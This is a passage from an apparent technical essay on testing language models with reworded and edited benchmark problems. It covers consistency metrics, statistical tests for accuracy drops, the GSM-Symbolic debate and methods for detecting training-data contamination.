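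### FormInv and theorems the model already knows

In other cases, most of the apparent inconsistency comes from compounding. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) took 50 true theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics and had GPT-4o reword each in about six ways. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every version true or false. DeepSeek V3 was right on 96.4% of the statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 86.0%, a gap of about 10 points. But DeepSeek V3 got every version right for 82% of the theorems and Haiku for 50%, a gap of 32 points.

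To see how much of this followed from accuracy alone, Thomas and Thomas randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the statements 10,000 times, recalculating its consistency each time. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy but breaks any link between errors on the same theorem. After shuffling, the gap in consistency between the best and worst models was 40.3 points, larger than the actual gap. The models' actual consistency was on average about 9 points higher than in the shuffled results, because each model's errors tended to fall on statements of the same theorems.

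Their alternative is the Conditional Inconsistency Rate, or CIR. It leaves out the theorems that a model gets wrong in the source wording:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\text{problems right in the source wording but wrong in at least one variant}}{\text{problems right in the source wording}}.$$

In the grid above, the model gets three problems right in the source wording and two of those wrong in another wording, so its CIR is 67%. Of the 43 theorems that every model got right in the source wording, DeepSeek V3 later got 2 wrong, a CIR of 4.7%, and Haiku got 18 wrong, a CIR of 41.9%.

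Prediction noise did not cause most of these flips. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each statement, 35.4% of the theorems that Haiku knew had at least one paraphrase for which at most two of its eight answers were correct. The figure was 10.6% for Claude Sonnet and 4.0% for DeepSeek V3. Haiku clearly stood out, but the models in the middle were too close to rank.

Compounding still affects CIR, although Thomas and Thomas argue that the objection no longer applies. CIR removes errors on the source wording, but it still counts a theorem as failed if even one of six paraphrases goes wrong. The models' accuracy over all versions of the 43 theorems ranged from 87% to 97%. If errors were independent, those accuracies over six paraphrases would give CIRs of 57% and 17%, a gap of 40 points. So the 37-point gap is again about what compounding would produce from a 10-point difference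 in accuracy. Counting the share of paraphrases that flip, instead of the share of theorems, would avoid the compounding.

The conference abstract of *FormInv* also calls CIR "largely orthogonal to accuracy", meaning almost unrelated. The full paper omits this claim and reports a correlation of −0.57 between CIR and accuracy, so more accurate models tend to flip less.

### Which changes to include

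Averaging over several kinds of change requires deciding how much each should count. In *FormInv*, Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the paraphrases that reversed a comparison, such as "$\sqrt{x} \ge 0$" into "$0 \le \sqrt{x}$", and GPT-4o failed none. When the paraphrase replaced a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors", GPT-4o failed 10.0% and Sonnet 6.0%. On a test with only these two kinds of paraphrase, Sonnet would have the lower failure rate if reversed comparisons were less than about 19% of the items, and GPT-4o would if they were more.

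No model did best on all eight kinds of paraphrase, so Thomas and Thomas conclude that the ranking depends on which kinds are chosen. Their reasoning is sound, but the evidence for this particular reversal in the ranking is weak. On a larger set of 103 theorems, Sonnet's failure rate on comparisons fell to 8.3%, apparently only 2 of 24 statements.

Romanou and colleagues compared rankings on a larger scale, ranking six open models on each benchmark before and after a single type of change. The order changed in 63% of cases. Extra quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings most, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt had no worked examples. For the three kinds of paraphrase, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.89.

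The 63% figure includes any change of order, even two nearly tied models trading places. With six models, swapping two adjacent ones gives a rank correlation of 0.94, so the paraphrases typically changed the order little more than that. The study ran each prompt only once, so we don't know how often rerunning the same prompts would have changed the order.

A few faulty variants can change how models rank. When Thomas and Thomas removed four suspect paraphrases from MathCheck, a benchmark with 129 groups of arithmetic problems, GPT-4o fell from second place to last among four models. The published percentages imply that, before the removal, each model was only one group ahead of the next.

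### Separating difficulty from wording

A model's scores vary because some problems are harder than others and because it gets some versions of the same problem right and others wrong. Romanou and colleagues split the total variance between these two sources.

Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of problem $i$ that the model gets right, and $\bar p$ the average of the $p_i$. Every mark is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the variance of all the marks is $\bar p - \bar p^2$. Adding and subtracting the average of the $p_i^2$, written $\overline{p_i^2}$, gives

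$$\bar p - \bar p^2 = \underbrace{\left(\overline{p_i^2} - \bar p^2\right)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\left(\bar p - \overline{p_i^2}\right)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

The first part is the variance of the $p_i$, which is zero if the model does equally well on every problem. The second is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero if the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong.

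For the grid of four problems:

| Problem | Marks | $p_i$ | $p_i^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.4531 | 0.1094 |

The total variance is 0.5625 − 0.5625² = 0.246. Difficulty contributes 0.4531 − 0.5625² = 0.137 and wording contributes the remaining 0.109, so wording accounts for 0.109/0.246 = 44% of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It was roughly half for most of the open models they tested and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

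These scores are hard to interpret because each prompt was run only once, so prediction noise is counted as an effect of wording. The score is therefore an upper limit on that effect, as stated in the paper. The scores also cover typos and deleted words, which most people wouldn't call rewording.

The score is also a share of the model's variance, so it can be high for a model that rarely fails. Suppose a model gets all four versions right on 99 problems and three of the four on one more. Its accuracy is 99.75%, but its brittleness score is 75%, because most of the variance is between versions of that one problem. Romanou and colleagues found the highest shares on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and suggest that many models have reached similar levels on these benchmarks. The score should therefore be reported with the total variance, or at least the accuracy.

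### Edits that change the answer

All the measures so far reward a model for keeping its answer. A model that replied "29" to anything resembling problem (A) would get a perfect score on every equivalent variant and fail only the altered version, where Mara gives away 7 pencils from each box. A test therefore needs to pair equivalent variants with small edits that change the correct answer.

All the theorems in *FormInv* were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have been perfectly consistent. As a control, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each theorem with one subtle edit, such as dropping a condition, and reworded those too. Sonnet averaged 93.2% and Haiku 89.3% across the true and false statements, while always answering "true" would score 50%. Haiku got every version right for 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones. Rewording led Haiku to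 reject true theorems more often than to accept false ones, so its poor consistency may partly come from a tendency to answer "false" when unsure.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made answer-changing edits to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edits of each problem, both as small as possible. The simple edit kept the method of solution, and the hard edit made the original method fail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025:

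| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edits are the better control because the hard edits require more advanced mathematics by design, so lower scores on them are expected. The simple edits also revealed one clear case of memorisation. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's public training set but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits.

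On the hard edits, the wrong answers are more informative than the score. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three people present in a specific order and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others, which makes the probability 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this general kind of memorisation.

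A tester can automatically record how often the model gives the original problem's answer to an edited problem whose correct answer has changed. *VisualFLIP* (2026) has a similar measure for paired images, and treats a missing answer as neither correct nor a repeat. The measure works best for problems with numerical answers, because a model choosing among only True, False and Unknown will often give the original answer by chance.

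Even a thorough rewrite of a problem's story can understate the drop in a model's accuracy if the answer stays the same. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave GSM8K problems new events and facts, such as a spreading rumour in place of a spreading plague, but kept the calculation. The 14 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 4.0 points on average, compared with 1.2 on ordinary paraphrases. On rewritten GSM-Symbolic problems, whose numbers already differed from GSM8K's, the loss relative to GSM8K was 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 on GSM-Symbolic itself.

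(The paper also reports a relative drop of 3.3% for the rewritten GSM8K problems. A relative drop can't be smaller than the drop in points, so the two figures must use different baselines.)

These losses probably overstate the effect of an ordinary rewrite, because Singh and colleagues ran three other models on the new problems and discarded many of those that all three got right or all three got wrong. With the strictest filter, the average relative drop on the combined variants was about 28%.

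Some of the variants also seem faulty, although people had checked the whole set. In one published example, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets and had 1% of her money left as change. The intended answer assumes that she started with $1,100 and spent $1,089 on 4 fruit baskets at 25 cents each and 1,088 vegetable baskets at a dollar each. If the wording is taken literally, she spent the full $1,100 and bought 1,099 vegetable baskets.

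The faulty variants provided one useful piece of evidence. During quality checks, the researchers found rewrites where the numbers had changed by mistake, making the stored answer wrong, yet models sometimes gave it anyway. The scoring counted these replies as correct.

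## Telling a real drop from chance

A model that scores 90% on the source problems and 88% on their variants may be worse at the variants, or the difference may be due to chance. To tell which, a tester needs to know how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and how many separate problems the variants come from. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic, probably the best-known result in this field, is largely about these numbers.

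### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a model answers 1,000 source problems and one equivalent variant of each. On 40 problems it goes from right to wrong, and on 20 it goes from wrong to right, so its score drops by 2 points. The other 940 pairs don't affect the difference, and McNemar's test leaves them out. If the rewrite makes no difference on average, each of the 60 changed pairs is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ pairs going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

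$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{60} = 6.67.$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time ($p \approx 0.01$). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. Some use a slightly more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the gap between $b$ and $c$ before squaring, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). Here that version gives a value of 6.02 and a $p$ of 0.014.

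With 100 pairs split 4 and 2, the drop is still 2 points, but there are only six coin tosses. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, so the tester should calculate the probability exactly. Six tosses split 4 to 2 or more unevenly 69% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a drop. A small test can still show a large effect. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, one method fixes eight of another's errors and introduces one new error, which gives an exact $p$ of 0.04 from only 20 problems.

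Ignoring the pairing wastes information. If the tester treats 90% and 88% as scores from two unrelated sets of 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference (its typical sampling error) is 1.4 points instead of 0.8, and $p$ rises to 0.15. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing when comparing two models on the same questions, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. That reason applies even more when one model answers two versions of each question.

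McNemar's test detects a net change in accuracy, so it misses flips that cancel out. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a repeat. It changed its verdict on seven items, four in one direction and three in the other, so $p$ was 1. To find out whether rewording causes flips, a tester needs the rerun baseline described earlier.

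### What a result above 0.05 means

A $p$ of 0.69 doesn't show that there is no drop. The 95% confidence interval, the range of drops reasonably compatible with the data, is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

For the 1,000 pairs, this is a drop of 0.5 to 3.5 points. For the 100 pairs, it runs from a gain of 2.8 points to a drop of 6.8. (The second interval is rough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.)

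To support a claim that rewording does no harm, the tester has to show that the confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes any drop large enough to matter. If only five answers in 1,000 pairs changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the 95% interval would extend about 0.6 percentage points on either side of zero, which is good evidence that any drop is small.

### Ten variants of one problem are not ten problems

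These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 variants come from 100 templates, with ten versions of each. If a model can't handle one template, it may fail all ten versions, and those ten failures amount to one. Comparing all ten with the same source answer makes this worse, because one lucky correct answer to the source can then be counted as several drops.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between results from the same template. With $m$ versions of each, $n$ rows of data carry about as much information as

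$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 rows are worth $1000/5.5 \approx 182$. The statistic of 6.67 shrinks to about 1.2, and $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.27.

Miller measured the effect in results from Anthropic's models. One benchmark was MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, so the versions of a problem are much like equivalent variants. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the correlation between versions of the same problem gave 1.62. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

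There are two common remedies. One is to resample whole templates:

1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep every row that belongs to each.
2. Calculate the drop in accuracy.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with six paraphrases of each question and also reports how large a change could have gone undetected.

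The other remedy is a mixed model, a regression that includes a separate term for the difficulty of each template. If $p$ is now the probability of a correct answer, and $V$ is 0 for a source problem and 1 for a variant, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta V + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the term for template $t$ and $\beta$ is the effect of being a variant. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, recommends models of this kind for benchmarks. It also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because the tester might have happened to pick unusual questions.

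### The original claim about GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 GSM8K problems and on 50 parallel sets of new versions, made from one template per problem. They reported that all the models did worse on the new versions. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the 50 new scores, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. ("All" was an overstatement. Their own results have o1-mini rising from 93.0% to 94.5%.)

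In an appendix, "GSM-Symbolic" uses a one-sample t-test to compare each model's scores on 50 variant test sets with its score on the original GSM8K questions. The difference was significant for almost all models, with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o as exceptions.

This t-test makes the evidence look far stronger than it is, because it treats the score on the original questions as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the 50 new sets, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.38 points. The standard error of that average is $3.38/\sqrt{50} = 0.48$ points, so the gap of 5.9 points is 12 standard errors. But the 88% is a single score on 100 questions, and a standard 95% interval for it is 80% to 93%, which includes 82.1%.

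### How much spread to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published figures. They began with the spread of scores across the 50 sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

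$$\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$$

points. For Gemma 2 9B, which averaged 79.1%, that is 4.1 points, so one would expect its best and worst scores out of 50 to be about 18 points apart. The actual gap was a little over 12. The spread was therefore no larger than ordinary sampling would produce, and in fact somewhat smaller.

They tested each model's drop with Fisher's exact test, which allows for error in both scores. Only three models did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1), and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. They then looked for a trend across models, using only one from each family because related models aren't independent. That left seven models. The drop was just significant when they chose the largest model in each family ($p = 0.047$) and just short of significance when they chose the smallest ($p = 0.078$).

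Two of those four significant results, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, should probably not count. The original paper gives identical GSM-Symbolic scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including these two, which is almost certainly a copying error. When other researchers reran them in 2026, Gemma 7B scored almost the same on the original questions (48.0%) and the new ones (47.7%), while Llama 3 8B did worse on the new ones, not better.

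Fisher's test is also too conservative here because it ignores the pairing. The originals and the new versions share 100 templates, so template difficulty affects both scores. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledged that a statistical model with a separate probability for each template would be better, but they didn't have results for individual questions.

The published figures allow a fairer check. If a model finds the original problems no easier than the other 50 versions, its original score should come from the same distribution as its other 50 scores. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average of those 50, which is unremarkable, but Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 above, which would be rare by chance. Nine of the 25 models score at least 1.96 standard deviations above, counting the doubtful Gemma 7B. That is far fewer models than the t-test indicated but more than Fisher's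 test did. This result applies only to these 100 templates.

### The reply from Apple

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that an ideal reasoner's results on a single grade-school problem should not vary at all, because somebody who truly understands the problem will solve it every time, whatever the names in it, and somebody who doesn't will fail every time. They found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed problems it had solved before, even when only the names had changed.

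If Gemma 2 9B had solved either all versions of each template or none, its scores on the 50 sets would have been identical. If the template had made no difference, the standard deviation of those scores would have been 4.1 points. It was 3.0, so the model's success depended quite a lot on the particular version.

But inconsistency doesn't establish a drop, because a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on new versions than on the originals. Perfect consistency is also a very strict standard for problems whose numbers change, since anyone can make a calculation error. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people's results vary too, but believe they vary very little on problems this simple.

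### A mixed model for 20 models

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the 25 models and so had a result for every question. All 20 are open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's four models because of cost and one Phi model for technical reasons.

They used the mixed model above, `Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)`, where `Id` is the template. They fitted it 2,000 times for each language model, resampling whole templates each time. Eight of the 20 language models had a significant drop. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer on a new version divided by the odds on an original, so 0.5 means the odds were half as high on the new version. Number size explains the last column, as described below.

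| Model | Originals | New versions | $p$ | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
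| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |

After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only Phi-2's drop was still significant. The count also depends somewhat on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, which fitted the mixed model only once per language model, found two additional significant drops.

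The other 12 models may also have dropped. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, more than two of the models in the table did, but its $p$ was 0.078. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The total score on only 100 originals can easily be off by 3 points, so a drop must be about 8 points or more for a test of one model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Making more versions from each template would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the originals.

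The finding that 19 out of 20 models scored lower on the new versions is also less conclusive than it looks. Every model answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones. The drop would be real, but it wouldn't show that the models had memorised anything.

### Larger numbers in the new versions

The original problems seem easier in one respect, which is that their numbers are smaller. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template printed in the original paper replaces a total of 62 toys with a number between 100 and 500, and 14 bouncy balls with 85 to 200, so it can't produce the problem it was made from.

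They estimated how much this could matter by testing two models on plain addition. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three of the template's calculations right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These figures come from a single template, which may not be typical.

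Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the questions. The new versions had significantly larger ones. At the point where the two distributions were furthest apart, the share of numbers below a given size differed by 12 percentage points. They then gave each question a score for number size,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n,$$

which adds up the logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For problem (A), with 3, 12 and 7, it is 2.4. If all three numbers were ten times as large, it would be 5.4.

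When they added this score to the mixed model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They conclude that large numbers account for half of the significant cases, but the odds ratios support this only in part. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size probably does explain much of its drop. Gemma 2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so its loss of significance doesn't show that number size explains its drop. Mathstral has the same adjusted odds ratio of 0.49 and still counts as significant, because its $p$ is 0.046 and Gemma 2B's is 0.081.

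Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection. They said they had to widen the ranges slightly to get enough versions from each template, and argued that models could handle numbers of this size. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B Instruct wrote in its solutions, and 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors therefore explain part of that model's drop, but probably not most of it.

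### Four other prompt formats

In all these tests, each question came after eight worked examples. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the examples' solutions in four formats and retested the eight models that had a significant drop. Two formats used plain language, one with simple steps and the other with headings for the given facts, the quantity to find and the solution. In the other two, the model wrote a short Python program, with or without the three-part structure, and a computer ran it to get the answer.

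| Format of the worked examples | Average change on the new versions | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points | 8 |
| Plain language | −4.0 points | 2 |
| Plain language with headings | −3.2 points | 1 |
| Program | +0.4 points | 1 |
| Program with headings | −1.3 points | 0 |

The drop and the effect of large numbers both nearly disappear when the computer does the arithmetic. In the clearest case, Phi-2 lost 20.3 points with the original format and 17.0 with the headings, but gained 3.6 when it wrote a simple program. Apparently, it could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones and struggled mostly with the arithmetic.

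The smaller drops in plain language are harder to interpret because the researchers retested only models that had already shown a large drop. Some of those drops were probably partly luck, so they would likely shrink in a second test whatever the format. Retesting the 12 other models would have provided a useful comparison.

Some drops also disappeared because the model did badly on the original questions too. With simple plain-language steps, Llama 3 8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, and many of its replies were empty. For Gemma 2B, Długosz and colleagues suggest that the headings helped the model keep track of which number belonged to which object. But compared with simple plain language, the headings raised its score on the new versions by only 3.6 points and lowered its score on the originals by 9 points.

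The results show that a drop on GSM-Symbolic can have several causes, including bad arithmetic. None of the 20 models is recent, so the results can't show how current models would perform.

### How many problems and how many variants

The number of source problems matters most. Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 variants and the correlation within a problem is 0.5:

| Source problems | Variants of each | Worth this many independent variants |
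|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 20 | 50 | 39 |

At this correlation, variants of 100 problems can never give a more precise score than 200 independent problems would, no matter how many variants the tester makes. Rerunning the same prompts has a similar limit. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

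The number of problems needed also depends on how often answers change. The next table shows how many independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the 0.05 level.

| True drop | If 6% of answers change | If 20% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 190 | 630 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 15,700 |

The test set of GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so even using all of them, a tester would probably miss a 1-point drop.

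A good plan for measuring an average drop is to use about 1,000 source problems with one variant of each kind. If people have to write the templates by hand, 200 or 300 templates with three to five versions each is a reasonable compromise. More variants per problem help when the tester wants to know how consistent a model is on individual problems, or which wordings make it fail. The tester should also run the source prompts several times, since each source answer may be compared with many variants. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can calculate the number of problems needed and adjust the standard errors for repeated samples.

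### Testing many models and many kinds of change

If 20 models have no real drop and each gets a test at the 0.05 level, on average one will show a significant difference by chance. Testing ten models on six kinds of prompt change takes 60 tests, which would give about three false positives if there were no real drops.

Holm's method limits the chance of getting any false positives. The tester sorts the $k$ $p$ values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/k$, the second with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first value that exceeds its threshold. In the study by Długosz and colleagues, Phi-2's $p$ value was well below the first threshold, 0.0025. Phi-3.5-mini's was 0.013, well above the second threshold, 0.0026, so the tests stopped there.

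The correction can matter for newer models too. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models separately on their rewritten GSM8K problems, before any filtering by difficulty, and found a significant drop for 11. Two of those 11 were Llama 4 models, with $p$ values of 0.014 and 0.035. Neither drop would remain significant under Holm's method, given that three other models had $p$ values above 0.05.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results a tester reports as significant, so it suits a first search for kinds of change worth studying further. Phi-2 would still be the only model in the GSM-Symbolic results with a significant drop.

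Either correction has to cover every test the researchers ran, including any they didn't report. It also helps to write down the main comparisons before running the models. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, the researchers fixed 28 of their 40 tests in advance and reported corrected results both for those 28 and for all 40.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real drops harder to detect, so it is best kept for claims about particular models or particular kinds of change. To find out whether language models in general do worse on variants, the tester can fit one mixed-effects model to all the results, with terms for the template and the language model, and test a single overall effect.

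## Finding out why a model fails on a variant

Suppose a model answers 29 to problem (A) but 24 when the prompt adds that 5 of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. The variant has passed every check, and the model gives the same two answers whenever the tester reruns the prompts. The failure is confirmed, but several explanations usually fit it, and much of the argument about whether models reason depends on which explanation researchers prefer.

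### Five explanations and their controls

| Possible cause | What the tester should see | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the source's wording | It does better on the source than on any variant, and may repeat the old answer after an edit that changes it | Write a new problem of the same difficulty, keep it private, and test it with its own variants. The gap should disappear. |
| It relies on a cue word | The error follows one word, such as "gives", into unrelated problems | Keep the word but change the calculation: "Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, and her brother gives her 7 more" (43) |
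| The variant is harder to read | Errors increase with length or awkward phrasing, and the wrong answers vary | Use an equally long or awkward rewrite without the suspected change |
| The model reads the variant differently, but reasonably | The wrong answers agree with each other, and some people give the same one | Add words that settle the meaning, and ask people to solve the variant without them |
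| It makes a slip in arithmetic | The steps set up the right calculation but get the wrong result | Let a program do the calculation, or use smaller numbers |

For the variant that mentions shorter pencils, the model's written steps are the easiest evidence to get. If they end in 3 × 12 − 7 − 5 = 24, the arithmetic is correct, but the model shouldn't have subtracted the 5. Using the sentence about the number 5 bus instead tests whether length or the extra number caused the error, and adding "but they still count" to the pencil sentence tests whether ambiguity did.

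If the model returns to 29 when the words are added, the result is hard to interpret, because the words clarify the meaning but also tell a careless solver what to do. The tester then needs people's answers to the variant without those words. If nearly everyone answers 29, the model was probably careless.

A model may have memorised a source problem and also make more mistakes on a version with larger numbers, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the other.

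### Evidence of memorisation

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for reworded copies of test problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found such copies in Olmo 3's data for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They then trained three small models on data that contained reworded copies of half the MuSR problems at that rate. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the copies.

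Such training could hide the gap in the first row of the table, though training on reworded copies barely improved scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and asked them to complete the rest word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly.

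They also edited each of the 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after he arrived. The models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the edited riddles. When a model had memorised a riddle more closely, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the edited version.

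This is unusually direct evidence, because general difficulty wouldn't make the same memory help with one version and hurt with the other. But the edits change the answer, so these aren't equivalent variants. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and the edited riddle still includes the question "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick.

### How DVD looks for training on variants

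Asking for a continuation won't work if the model trained only on a reworded copy. The method DVD, which Liang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is meant for this case. They assume that a model that has seen a variant of a problem sometimes follows the remembered solution and sometimes produces a fresh one, so its answers should vary in an unusual way. DVD measures this as follows:

1. Give the model the same problem 50 times, with some randomness in how it picks each token.
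2. In each reply, find the 20 tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.
3. Add up the logarithms of those probabilities and divide by the length of the reply.
4. Calculate the variance of the 50 results. A high variance suggests contamination.

If remembered and fresh replies have average scores $\mu_M$ and $\mu_U$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, and a share $\pi$ of the replies is remembered, the total variance is

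$$\sigma^2 + \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_M-\mu_U)^2.$$

Suppose the averages are −0.05 and −0.15 and $\sigma$ is 0.02. The variance is 0.0004 with only fresh replies and 0.0029, about seven times as high, with an even mixture. But if every reply follows the remembered solution, the second term is zero again. By this reasoning, DVD could miss the problems that a model has memorised most thoroughly.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned open models on variants of difficult mathematics and science questions, so they knew which problems were contaminated. For the Qwen2.5 models, DVD's AUC (the probability that a contaminated problem gets a higher score than a clean one) was between 0.67 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. DVD usually beat the older methods, although Liang and colleagues report that it did so consistently. In one test of the 32-billion-parameter model, an older method scored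 0.681 and DVD 0.667.

An AUC of 0.74 means that DVD ranks about a quarter of such pairs wrongly, so its result for a single problem is weak evidence. Part of the score may also reflect reply length. If the 20 logarithms add up to −40, a reply of 200 tokens scores −0.2 and one of 800 tokens scores −0.05, so a clean problem with both short and long solutions could look contaminated. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to length, and that contamination in real training data may look different from the contamination they produced by fine-tuning.

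Even correctly detecting contamination shows only that the model has trained on something similar to the test problem. To show that memorization caused the failures, a tester would have to find that rewriting lowers the model's accuracy more on contaminated problems than on equally difficult clean ones.

### What the written steps show

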